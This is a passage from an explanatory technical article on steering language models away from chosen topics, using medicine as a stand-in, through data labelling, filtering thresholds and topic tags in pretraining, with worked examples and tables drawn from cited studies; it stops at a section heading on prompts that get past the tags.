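# Steering language models away from chosen topics with training tags and data filtering

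## What it means to steer a language model away from a topic

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A computer can produce a letter, a recipe or an essay by repeatedly picking a piece, adding it to the passage and running the model again. Steering a language model away from a topic means changing the model, or the way a computer picks text from it, so that it stops writing about that topic but still writes equally well about everything else. Some reasons for doing this are commercial, such as keeping gore out of a story generator for children. Others concern safety, such as preventing a general assistant from helping someone make a pathogen.

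Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, set out to build models that were bad at medicine but still good at biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous topics because the models they could train were too small to show any dangerous ability. Medicine and biology share much of their vocabulary, so removing one while keeping the other is realistically hard. Later sections return to this example.

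### How a model picks up topics from web text

The pieces that a model predicts are tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Everything to the right of the bar is the context, which includes any prompt a user has typed. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text, and this objective makes no reference to topics.

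Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers usually collect and clean text, pretrain on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, and then refine the resulting base model with smaller datasets, a step known as fine-tuning. Most of the pretraining text is a mixed web corpus, meaning text from many kinds of web page in which topics overlap within and between documents. Such a corpus can be built with little sorting by subject. For example, OpenWebText, a public corpus of about 8 million documents, consists of English pages longer than 128 tokens that were linked from Reddit posts with a popularity score of at least 3.

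A page in such a corpus might read like this (the text is invented):

> We left the car park at nine and followed the river to the old mill. The meadow is full of ticks, which wait on grass stems and climb onto any deer or dog that brushes past. A week later Anna had a red ring on her calf, and the doctor put her on doxycycline. The café at the mill does a very good plum cake.

Those four sentences cover a walk, some biology, some medicine and a cake. Few people would classify the page as medical, yet training rewards the model for predicting an antibiotic after "the doctor put her on", which teaches it a little medicine, and these small amounts add up. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 on English documents containing occasional French phrases; its developers could still get some basic French out of it. *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*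 (Rallio, 2023) also points out that training pipelines often cut a text at an arbitrary point, such as the middle of a paragraph, so the model may see the sentence about Anna's leg without the walk that preceded it.

Since nobody tells the model what kind of page it is reading, it has to work that out from the context. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, put this in a formula for a corpus with just two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. Write $x_t$ for the next token, $x_{<t}$ for the context, and $q$ for the probability, judged from the context, that the page comes from Reddit. The prediction is then a weighted average of what each source would lead one to expect:

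$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = q\,p_{\text{Reddit}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + (1-q)\,p_{\text{Wikipedia}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The weight $q$ is the model's estimate of the source, and whoever writes the context controls it. A few Reddit-like sentences can make the model write like Reddit, and context can shift the subject in the same way. Suppose that a medical sentence comes next 90% of the time on medical pages and 1% of the time elsewhere. If the context suggests a 2% chance that the page is medical, the next sentence is medical about 3% of the time. If the context mentions a rash and a doctor, and the estimate rises to 70%, the next sentence is medical about 63% of the time, even though the model's parameters haven't changed.

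### Not raising the topic, not continuing it, not knowing it

People who ask for a model that "stays off medicine" may mean any of three things. They may want a model that does not bring up medicine unprompted, so that a story about a picnic would not include a trip to the emergency ward. They may want a model that does not continue the topic when a prompt raises it, so that it would not complete "The doctor looked at the rash and" with a diagnosis. Or they may want a model that lacks medical knowledge and would fail a medical exam no matter how cleverly someone questioned it. In each case the restriction should cover medicine but not biology, so it would apply to doxycycline but not to ticks.

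The difference between raising a topic and continuing one is clear in *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which measured toxic language. GPT-2 wrote first with no prompt, then from the first halves of real web sentences, some toxic and some not, and an automatic classifier scored the results. The table gives the chance of at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts, for the original GPT-2 and for two versions trained further for the study on about 150,000 documents.

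| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Trained further with "toxic" and "non-toxic" tags, writing under the non-toxic tag | 26% | 44% | 84% |
| Trained further on non-toxic text only | 9% | 23% | 59% |

Training on non-toxic text cut the rate of toxic output by almost three quarters when the model had no prompt, but by only a third after toxic prompts. Testing only without prompts would therefore have made the training look much more effective than it was. The percentages do not carry over to medicine, because toxicity is more a tone than a subject, and a small amount of further training on one small model is little evidence of what tags can do from the start of pretraining. The test design does carry over, since a model steered away from medicine can also be tested both without prompts and with prompts on the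 topic.

Telling a model to avoid a subject may not be enough to stop it from discussing that subject. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) reports that OpenHermes, a family of open chat models, brought up a subject slightly more often when the prompt said to avoid it than when the prompt had no such instruction. When asked about the subject directly, the models often answered anyway, or answered and then apologised. Today's models follow instructions far better, but these models failed because an instruction to avoid medicine, for example, also puts the word "medicine" into the context.

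A model that doesn't know about a topic may still talk about it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) examines machine unlearning, which tries to remove things from finished models. It distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's output, and argues that neither guarantees the other. For example, a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, and the model might still produce something that looks like Spiderman, because such models generalise beyond their examples. Similarly, when Rathi and Radford put common health questions to models trained on data filtered for medicine, the models still produced medical words. A second language model rated their answers four times less relevant and coherent, and ten times less correct, than those of a model trained on everything.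 This is roughly how a model that doesn't know medicine should answer, but it is a poor result for anyone who wanted the model to avoid the subject, since bad medical advice may well be worse than good advice.

Suppression's weakness is that the knowledge stays in the model. Rathi and Radford cite many studies in which attackers recovered suppressed abilities with crafted prompts or a little fine-tuning. The case for suppression is largely practical. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, calls it more pragmatic because true removal often means changing all of a model's parameters, whereas suppression can act on the input, the internal state or the next-token scores.

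The right goal depends on who will control the model. A children's story generator needs a model that does not introduce gore or continue it when a child brings it up. A developer who publishes a model's parameters has more reason to remove the model's knowledge of the topic, because anyone who downloads them can leave off a tag or delete an instruction.

### From labelled film reviews to CTRL

Steering with labels is older than today's large models. Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, collected about a million film reviews, split them into 2.8 million sentences and gave each sentence six labels. Four described style, such as length or whether the writer used "I" and "my". The other two described content, giving the reviewer's verdict and a "theme" (plot, acting, production, effects or other). The model predicted each word from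 the preceding words and the labels, which changed $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ to $p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)$, where $c$ is the set of labels. To generate text, one sets the labels and runs the model.

Depending on the theme, between 91.7% and 99.9% of the generated sentences matched the request. Ficler and Goldberg also tested a combination they had withheld from training, sentences about the plot in a personal voice. All of the sentences the model generated for it were personal, and 82.4% were about the plot. However, the theme labels came from word lists, and the scoring was automatic, presumably with the same lists. A sentence about an actor that used none of the listed words would have counted as "other" in both training and testing.

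Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, applied the method at a much larger scale. At Salesforce, they trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters, more than any other publicly released language model of the time, on 140 GB of text. Every training sequence began with a control code, which is a tag in the sense used here. Labelling so much text by hand was not feasible, so they took the codes from information the text already carried, mostly its source: Wikipedia, Books for Project Gutenberg, Reviews for Amazon, and one code for each of several dozen Reddit forums. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote about screams and a weeping spider under the Horror code, and wrote a satisfied customer's review under the Reviews code.

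CTRL's source codes name where a text comes from rather than its topic, though some look like topic codes. "Pregnancy" stands for a forum where expectant parents talk, and "Horror" for a forum of scary stories. Each source covers many topics, and a topic such as medicine appears in encyclopaedia articles, news, novels and complaints about relatives, so no choice among these codes shuts it out. One Horror sample, generated without a prompt, begins with a narrator whose mother is a hospital nurse. CTRL also accepted web addresses as codes, and these came closer to naming a topic. Changing "style" to "politics" in an invented CNN address for an interview with George Clooney changed the output from a piece about his acting to one about Donald Trump.

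Gehman and colleagues also tested CTRL, and their results suggest that a code naming a text's source does little to counter a toxic prompt. Without a prompt, the Wikipedia code produced clearly less toxic text than the code for general web pages. After a toxic prompt, the chance of generating toxic text at least once in 25 attempts was 82% with the Wikipedia code and 85% with the web code.

Even a true topic code may not keep a model away from a different topic, because asking for one subject doesn't exclude others. Suppose every cooking page in a corpus has a "cooking" code, and 3% of the sentences on those pages concern medical matters such as allergies and diets for diabetics. A model that has learned the code perfectly will reproduce that proportion, so 3% of the sentences it writes when asked for cooking will be about medicine. A code for medicine doesn't help much either if the labeller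 put it only on the obviously medical pages, because the pages without it then include the walk by the river.

Excluding a topic requires a clean tag, which states that a person or program has checked a text for that topic, such as medicine, and found none of it. Ficler and Goldberg's "other" label was close to a clean tag. It marked sentences that contained no word from the four lists, and when they asked for "other", only about one generated sentence in a thousand touched on a listed theme. But "other" excluded all four themes together, and no label excluded just one of them, such as acting, while allowing the rest.

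### The options at hand

A developer who wants to steer a model away from medicine can tag each piece of training text as medical or clean, then have the trained model write under the clean tag. Korbak and colleagues did much the same in 2023, with tags marking whether people would prefer the text. Rallio compares such tags to the content labels on fan-fiction sites and films. But developers must choose the tags before training starts, and Castillo and colleagues observe that a developer who later wants to steer by something else has to start over.

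Steering at generation time changes a trained model's next-token probabilities without changing the model itself. *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (Zandie and Mahoor, 2021) did this by combining a trained model with statistics on which words go with which topic, although it steered towards a chosen topic rather than away from one.

Filtering removes the medical text from the training data or leaves it out of the calculation that updates the model. Of these methods, only filtering aims to produce a model that does not know medicine. It can work on whole documents or, as in Rathi and Radford's experiments, on single tokens. In the page about the walk, filtering by token would mean hiding the word "doxycycline" and keeping the word "ticks".

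## Defining the topic and labelling the corpus

Tagging and filtering both start from labels. Before a developer can mark a page as clean or hide the word "doxycycline", someone has to decide what counts as medicine and how much text each label should cover. A program then does nearly all the labelling, usually by scoring each piece of text and flagging it if the score is above a threshold the developer sets. The program's labelling errors affect what the model learns.

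### Where medicine ends

Rathi and Radford defined medicine with two lists. They included symptoms, diagnoses and treatments, medical devices, the drug industry, human physiology, and the study of viruses, immunity and the nervous system. They excluded psychiatry and psychology, pregnancy and childcare, public health, health policy, cosmetic surgery, wellness, and casual mentions of body parts. The lists look odd as a definition of medicine because Rathi and Radford chose them mostly to match the exam questions on which they would later test their models. This suits an experiment because the labels and the test cover the same topics. A developer worried about bad medical advice would want to include psychiatric drugs and complications of pregnancy.

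*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) defines the topic differently. Its scheme for sorting web pages, WebOrganizer, has a Health topic that includes medicine, mental health, wellness, nutrition and veterinary science, but it puts health insurance under finance and biology under science and technology. A page about living with depression therefore counts as Health in WebOrganizer but not as medicine for Rathi and Radford, so a claim that a model avoids medicine means little unless the developer defines the term.

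Developers can also define a topic by example. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models that knew little of the biology relevant to weapons, and started from an existing collection of 24,453 documents on such subjects. Examples of the unwanted topic alone don't show where it ends, so the team also gave their labeller ordinary biology documents that experts had marked as acceptable. For medicine, the most useful examples would likewise come from just outside the boundary, such as a page on how ticks find a host.

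### Document, segment or token

The table shows what a perfect labeller would do, at each size of unit, with the four-sentence page about the walk to the mill.

| Unit that gets a label | Text flagged | Medical text missed | Other text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole page, by its main topic | None | The rash, the doctor and the drug | None |
| Whole page, if it contains any medicine | Everything | None | The walk, the ticks and the cake |
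| Sentence | The sentence about Anna | None | "A week later" |
| Token | "red ring", "doctor", "doxycycline" | Perhaps "put her on" | None |

WebOrganizer labels each page by its most prominent topic, so it would probably label this page as travel or outdoor activities. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a labelled web corpus from the company Essential AI, allows an optional second label for each page. A second label would help with an article split between hiking and Lyme disease, but a topic that takes up only one sentence in four may not get one.

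Segments are a compromise between whole pages and single tokens. If a developer cuts pages into fixed runs of, say, 30 tokens, some runs will start on one subject and end on another. Cutting at sentence ends avoids this, but a short sentence can lose its meaning on its own. For example, "She finished the course on Sunday" is medical if the previous sentence is about antibiotics, but not if it is about pottery. Labellers therefore need to consider more of the surrounding text when the units are smaller.

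Many web pages mix medical text with other subjects. When Rathi and Radford ran their token labeller over FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens. In 37%, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical, and the remaining 40% or so had some medical tokens but no more than a tenth. Their separate labeller for whole documents flagged 18% of the corpus, and only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Labelling by document therefore missed medical text in some pages and included text on other subjects in the pages it flagged.

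The true share of pages without any medicine is probably higher than 23%, because a single mislabelled token is enough to exclude a document. These counts also may not hold for the web at large, because FineWeb-Edu has a higher proportion of medical text. Wettig and colleagues found that the quality filter behind FineWeb-Edu raised the share of health text in their own corpus from 6.5% to 14.3%.

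### Keyword lists and classifiers

The simplest labeller is a list of words. A program flags any document that contains one of them, or several, which takes little compute even on a huge corpus. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) describes how such lists miss harmful pages that use none of the listed words and flag harmless pages that use a listed word to explain or discuss something.

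Recall and precision measure these errors separately. Recall is the share of on-topic text that the labeller finds, and precision is the share of flagged text that is on topic. A list of every medical word in the dictionary would have high recall but poor precision, because "operation", "shot" and "culture" also have non-medical meanings.

O'Brien and colleagues used a list of key terms as the first stage of their filtering. They used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to extract the terms from their example documents, and let through every document with fewer than two of those terms. This cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents. In the full process, a trained classifier then checked the rest.

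A classifier of this kind is a small language model that developers train further on labelled examples so that it can score how likely a new text is to be on the topic. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 documents and applied both stages to the data for a late phase of training. Keywords alone would have removed 9.36% of the documents in that data, but the classifier cleared nearly half of these, so only 4.96% were removed. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the language model.

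Most classifiers learn from labels produced by a larger language model. For WebOrganizer, for example, Wettig and colleagues started from existing web directories and drafted 24 topics and 24 formats, such as news article, tutorial and personal blog. They had Llama 3.1 405B sort sample pages, read its answers and revised the categories. They merged comment sections with discussion forums because the model had trouble telling them apart. Other researchers also use language models to write the list of topics, which saves effort but gives up the human oversight that Wettig and colleagues valued.

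For each page, Wettig and colleagues gave the large model the text, the web address, five worked examples of borderline pages and the 24 topics in random order, lettered A to X. They took the probabilities it gave the letters as a measure of its confidence. Labelling the whole corpus this way would have cost too much, so they trained a 140-million-parameter classifier to imitate the answers. They trained it first on a million pages labelled by a cheaper 8-billion-parameter Llama, then on 80,000 labelled by the 405-billion-parameter one.

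The small classifier agreed with the large model on 93.5% of test pages, and on 87.1% for the worst topic, counting only the 86% of pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident. Pages like the one about the walk probably make up much of the excluded 14%, so agreement across all pages may be lower. The large model is also an imperfect standard, since reshuffling the options and examples changed about 2% of its answers on the pages it was confident about.

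The formats could be as useful as the topics for steering a model. Combining the two gives 576 categories, so a developer could flag health pages from question-and-answer forums but keep health pages that are creative writing. A story set in a hospital would then stay in the clean text, which the developer may not want.

*Essential-Web v1.0* took the same approach further, labelling 23.6 billion documents in twelve categories, including a subject code modelled on library catalogues. Its classifier has half a billion parameters and came within 3% of its 32-billion-parameter teacher on a measure of agreement between labellers. Labelling took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or a week on 512 chips. Anyone can now retrieve the documents on a subject with a short database query. However, Essential AI built the labels for collecting text, and missing a few medical pages matters much less when collecting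 them than when trying to exclude them.

### Scoring a page with a trigger phrase

Ngo and colleagues, at the company Cohere, found a way to label documents without any labelled examples. They wrote short statements typical of the text they wanted to remove, such as "Antifa is anti-American", and called them trigger phrases. They then took the beginning of each document, added a trigger phrase to the end, and measured how probable a language model found the phrase in that position. For a document $d$ and a trigger phrase $t$, the score is

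$$s(d) = \log p(t \mid d)$$

The idea is that a phrase follows more naturally from a page that already makes a similar argument. A developer could try the method on medicine with a phrase like "Ask your doctor about the right dose", which is more likely to follow an article on antibiotics than a cake recipe. Changing the topic only requires a new phrase.

Eleven people from the company checked the results by reading samples. They judged 9.43% of the flagged documents harmful, compared with 0.66% of the documents the method would keep, but 83.16% of the flagged documents were ordinary. The method also missed many harmful documents. Ngo and colleagues describe the flagged group as the top tenth of the corpus by score. If so, flagged harmful documents made up about 0.94% of the corpus and unflagged ones another 0.59%, so the method would have found about 61% of all harmful documents. For the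 final dataset, the team set a stricter threshold and removed 3.7% of the documents.

The method has practical limits too. It worked with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, but models of 128 and 355 million parameters did not reliably find the right text. Memory limits restricted the document excerpt and phrase to a combined 384 tokens, so a medical passage halfway down a long page would not affect the score. Phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia, which Ngo and colleagues attributed to the amount of news in their corpus. A topic that is rare in the scoring model's training data may therefore be hard to find this way.

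### Labelling single tokens

Labels for single tokens are harder to get because nobody has a large corpus with every medical word marked. Rathi and Radford derived theirs from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent each token as it processes text. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites each list as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Many of these features each respond to a single recognisable theme, such as drug names.

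Rathi and Radford took a ready-made autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After discarding features whose descriptions fitted poorly, they had 600 medical ones. They then labelled tokens by two rules:

- A token is medical if at least two medical features respond to it very strongly, at four or more standard deviations above their average.
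- A token next to a medical one is also medical if at least one medical feature responds to it at all. The program repeats this rule until no more labels change.

Requiring two features guards against errors from vague ones, since a feature for "health and medical information" may also respond to plain biochemistry. The rule about neighbours extends labels from words to phrases, so all of "insert the catheter" counts as medical, not just "catheter".

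Rathi and Radford used these labels to train a small classifier, because running a 9-billion-parameter model over a whole corpus would take too much compute. They sampled 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, from 128,000 academic papers and web pages. The classifier combines two small language models, one processing text from left to right and the other from right to left, because a word's meaning can depend on the words on either side. For example, they may show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. Each token's score is a weighted sum of the two models' activations.

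They reported accuracy as F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number and is high only when both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On web pages, the final token classifier reached an F1 of 0.894, against 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a bigger general-purpose model. A version for whole documents reached 0.941. The token classifier's score measures agreement with the autoencoder labels, and the document classifier's score measures agreement with a language model's judgements, so neither measures agreement with a doctor.

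A developer may not need the autoencoder. Rathi and Radford had a language model label whole sentences or documents, then gave every token the label of the text around it. The resulting token classifier was only slightly worse than one trained with the autoencoder. When they trained classifiers on the output of a deliberately weak labeller, the token classifier outperformed that labeller, while the document classifier did worse than it. These results cover one topic and one family of models, but they suggest that labelling by token can partly make up for poor labels.

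### Setting the threshold

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents and 1% of them, or 10,000, are on the unwanted topic. At a given threshold, a labeller with 98% recall finds 9,800 of these and misses 200. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 990,000 documents, or 9,900. Only 9,800 of the 19,700 flagged documents are on the topic, so precision is just under 50%, even though the labeller is right about 99% of the corpus.

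The reason is that the topic is rare. If $\pi$ is the share of documents on the topic, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of other documents that the labeller wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same labeller would have a precision of 94% if 14% of the documents were on the topic, which is roughly the share of health text in FineWeb-Edu. Its precision would be 99% on a test set that was half medical. A published precision is therefore a poor guide to precision on another corpus unless the topic is about equally common in both.

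Lowering the threshold makes the labeller flag more text, both on and off the topic. The middle row of this table is the example above, and the other two rows are for the same labeller. All the figures are invented.

| Threshold | Recall | Other documents flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Missed documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.5% | 5% | 9,950 | 49,500 | 17% | 50 |
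| Middle | 98% | 1% | 9,800 | 9,900 | 50% | 200 |
| High | 90% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% | 1,000 |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low finds 150 more documents on the topic but adds 39,600 false flags, or 264 for each additional document found. That may be worthwhile when the topic is dangerous and the corpus is large, but not if the falsely flagged documents are mainly biology text that the developer wants to keep. False flags do less harm in tagging than in filtering, because wrongly tagged text stays in the training data.

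A second labeller can reduce the trade-off between precision and recall. Suppose a slower, more accurate one re-examines the 19,700 flagged documents, keeping 99% of the correct flags and removing 90% of the false ones. Precision rises to 91%, recall falls only to 97%, and the slow labeller processes just 2% of the corpus. However, it can't recover the 200 documents that the first labeller missed, so the first stage should favour recall.

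Developers have set very different thresholds for filtering. *WanJuan-CC* (2024), an English web dataset screened for unsafe content, used a conservative list of 36,289 words to avoid deleting too much, and relied on toxicity and pornography classifiers to catch unsafe content the list missed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) needed a corpus with almost no discussion of AI for its experiments, so it used a high-recall keyword filter, which flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The paper describes this approach as probably unsuitable for production models.

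One project may need two thresholds. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ranked the pages of FineWeb-Edu by how medical they were and removed the highest-scoring ones until they had taken out 20% of the tokens. They also trained their models to predict some of the removed text badly, using only the top 5%. The stricter threshold makes sense for this training because removing a biology page by mistake loses some data, but training a model to do badly on that page could damage knowledge the developer wants to keep.

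### Text that labellers get wrong

Some web text is hard to label at any threshold. Keyword lists miss euphemisms. For example, a post about an uncle who "lost his fight with the big C" contains no medical term. A labeller built on a language model is more likely to catch euphemisms, provided that they were in use when the model's training data was collected. Ngo and colleagues warn that their method may miss text about later events, and new slang for drugs or illnesses would presumably cause the same problem.

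An English word list also misses most medical pages in Spanish or Polish. Trigger phrases may share this weakness. In the human check by Ngo and colleagues, text that was unreadable or not in English made up 5.88% of the documents to keep but only 1.55% of those to remove. One likely cause is that an English trigger phrase is improbable after a Polish page, whatever the page's topic.

In other cases the words are plain, and the label depends on how they are used. One passage in Rathi and Radford's corpus describes cheesemakers who spray *Penicillium* spores on the rind, which a poorly chosen keyword list would group with text about antibiotics. When the target is a kind of harm, the label also depends on the text's purpose. Ngo and colleagues wanted to keep encyclopaedia articles about racism and pages that argue against it, but such text made up 5.86% of what their method flagged and only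 0.80% of what it kept. Steering by topic partly avoids this problem, because an article that debunks a quack cure is still about medicine.

Labelling errors can also affect some groups of people more than others. Common lists of offensive words include "gays", "jews" and "homosexual", so they flag a sentence about gay people's political power along with actual abuse. Welbl and colleagues raised this problem in 2021, as did *Detoxifying language models risks marginalizing minority voices* (Xu and colleagues, 2021). Ngo and colleagues responded by removing words such as "asian" from their own list.

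More recent evidence supports this. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering strategies these reports described. The filters reduced harmful content but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination even less represented in the data. A filter for medicine could plausibly reduce the representation of people with chronic illnesses or disabilities, who may mention a diagnosis while writing about work, travel or their children. Ngo and colleagues recommend always evaluating a filter like theirs before deploying it. Reading a sample of the flagged pages would show whether the filter was catching this kind of writing.

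## Training a model with topic tags

Once the text is labeled, a developer can turn the labels into tags and train a model on the tagged text. Pretraining runs as usual, with the tags as extra tokens in the text. The developer has to decide where to put the tags, whether to train the model to predict them, how much text to leave untagged, and when in training to start using tags. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from tags for toxicity, quality or source rather than topic.

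### Putting tags into the text

Take the page about the walk to the mill. With a label for every sentence, and one tag each for clean and medical text, it would look like this in the training data (the tags are in capitals):

> CLEAN We left the car park at nine and followed the river to the old mill. CLEAN The meadow is full of ticks, which wait on grass stems and climb onto any deer or dog that brushes past. MEDICAL A week later Anna had a red ring on her calf, and the doctor put her on doxycycline. CLEAN The café at the mill does a very good plum cake.

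The full procedure has five steps.

1. The developer cuts each document into segments, and the labeller scores each one.
2. A program compares each score with the threshold and puts the matching tag in front of the segment.
3. The program leaves some text without tags, so that the model also learns to work without them.
4. The model trains on the result, predicting each token from the tokens and tags before it.
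5. To generate text, the developer starts with the clean tag and sets the probability of the medical tag to zero.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that tags worked substantially better in front of each sentence or line than in front of whole documents. If the whole page about the walk had a single clean tag, the model would learn to predict "doxycycline" under that tag.

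The training pipeline can also separate text from its tag when it cuts a long document into several sequences, because only the first sequence includes the tag at the top. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, repeated the tag at the start of every sequence. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, started every sequence with a new document, which meant discarding some text. They also blocked attention between documents in the same sequence, so a tag could affect only its own document.

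### The objective

Ordinary pretraining maximises the log probability of the training text. Conditional training does the same for text with tags in it. Write $x^i$ for the $i$-th segment of a document, $x^i_j$ for the $j$-th token in that segment, $c^i$ for the segment's tag, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. The objective for one document is then

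$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{i}\Big[\log p_\theta(c^i \mid c^{<i},x^{<i})+\sum_{j}\log p_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^i_{<j},c^{\le i},x^{<i})\Big]$$

The first term rewards the model for predicting the tag from the earlier segments and their tags. The second rewards it for predicting each word of the segment from everything before that word, including the segment's own tag. Training adjusts $\theta$ to increase the sum of $\mathcal{L}$ over all documents.

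Korbak and colleagues used both loss terms. Gao and colleagues dropped the first, so their model read the tags but never had to predict them. In early trials, they had found that training the model to predict the tags slightly lowered its scores on standard tests. Fan and colleagues also left the tags out of the loss.

Including the first term teaches the model how likely a medical tag is at any point in a text, so a developer can use it as a built-in detector of medical content. However, the model may also generate a medical tag itself and then continue with medical content. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues blocked the unwanted tag during generation.

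In their tests for toxicity and personal data, they put the wanted tag at the start and blocked all further tags, so every sentence after the first lacked its own tag, which had rarely happened in training. For code, they let the model put the wanted tag before each new line and deleted the tags afterwards. This is closer to the training data and seems safer for a topic, which can return several sentences later, but the paper does not compare the two methods.

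The objective also limits how well a clean tag can work. In the earlier example of a million documents, at the middle threshold, 980,300 documents would get the clean tag, including 200 on the unwanted topic that the labeller missed. A model that learned this corpus perfectly and wrote from the clean tag alone would produce a document on the topic about 0.02% of the time. At the high threshold, with 1,000 missed documents, the figure would be 0.1%. More training cannot lower these rates, because the missed documents have the clean tag too.

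### Leaving some text without tags

A model trained with a tag on every document does worse when tested without one. Gao and colleagues showed this with models of 1.6 billion parameters, using the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, as the tag. They tested the models without tags on ten standard question sets. "Mixed" here means that untagged documents appeared throughout training.

| Training data | Average accuracy without tags |
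|---|---|
| No tags | 55.7% |
| Tags on every document | 50.3% |
| Tags on 90%, mixed with 10% untagged | 56.4% |
| Tags for the first 90% of training, none for the last 10% | 56.7% |

They chose the last arrangement and named it MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". It worked best when the final 10% to 20% of training was untagged. Fan and colleagues preferred to mix the untagged 10% in throughout training, so that every intermediate version of the model works without tags.

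Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences untagged. This made the model's predictions slightly more like those of GPT-3, a much larger model they used as a benchmark for general ability, and barely reduced control. They suspected that the model had been unfamiliar with untagged text, and that including a little of it in training was enough to fix this.

A developer who always generates under the clean tag could probably manage with similarly little untagged text. More helps if the same model must also serve people who don't use tags, or if the developer plans to use guidance, which compares the model's predictions with and without the tag. But without a tag, the model can write about any topic in the corpus, so deleting the medical tag before publishing the model would not be enough to stop users from generating medical text.

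### Korbak and colleagues' experiment

Later studies of tags in pretraining build on the experiment by Korbak and colleagues. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens. Each segment had either a "good" or a "bad" tag in front of it, and the team repeated the experiment for three properties:

- **Toxicity.** A classifier trained on online comments estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic.
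- **Personal data.** A program counted names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details, relative to the length of the sentence.
- **Code style.** Another program counted breaches of PEP 8, the style guide for the Python programming language, on each line.

Good results on these three properties may not carry over to topics. Toxicity is mostly a matter of tone, personal data consists of particular kinds of words and numbers, and PEP 8 mainly governs layout. A program can usually detect each property within one sentence or a few lines, but identifying a topic often requires the surrounding sentences as well.

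The team compared five training objectives with ordinary pretraining. Two of them, reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression, come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from scores.

| Objective | What it does with poorly scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Keeps it under the "bad" tag | The best balance of control and general ability overall |
| Filtering | Drops documents with a poor average score and repeats the rest | Best or second-best control, but the largest loss of ability on two of the three tasks |
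| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of each of its tokens | Much less toxicity, but little effect on personal data or code style |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight | Slightly better control and a clear loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight if it scores below what the model expected | Much the same as reward-weighted regression |

To measure control, the team had each model write 4,096 passages without a prompt and averaged their scores. Average toxicity was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the conditionally trained model using the "good" tag, about thirteen times lower. The score was still falling when training ended. Filtering did better than tags on only one task, code style.

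The improvement may look larger than it was because the same program labelled the training data and scored the output, as was probably the case with Ficler and Goldberg's film reviews. A topic test designed this way would miss any euphemism that the labeller failed to detect.

The tags had little effect on general ability in English. After further training on a set of language-understanding tasks, the model with toxicity tags averaged 71.4 points, the model with personal-data tags 72.5, and the ordinary model 72.1. The tagged model's output was somewhat less varied than the ordinary model's, but it did not become repetitive. But the tagged model did worse than the ordinary one on a test of writing working programs. When each model had 100 attempts at a problem, only filtering closed the gap.

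Korbak later explained that only about the safest 5% of sentences got the "good" tag. The rest got the "bad" tag, so most "bad" text was ordinary. For filtering, the team kept the best-scoring 25% of documents and trained on them about four times over. The comparison between tags and filtering therefore also compared a strict threshold on sentences with a looser one on documents.

Such a strict threshold would be hard to use for a topic. If 95% of sentences got the medical tag, very little medical text would get the clean one. But the sentence about ticks would probably get the medical tag too, and a model writing under the clean tag would avoid biology along with medicine. A strict threshold does less harm for toxicity, because few people want a model to write mildly toxic text.

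A third tag for doubtful text would keep the medical tag accurate, but it would not restore biology to the clean text. To do that, the developer would need a better labeller or a looser threshold.

### Prompts written to get past the tags

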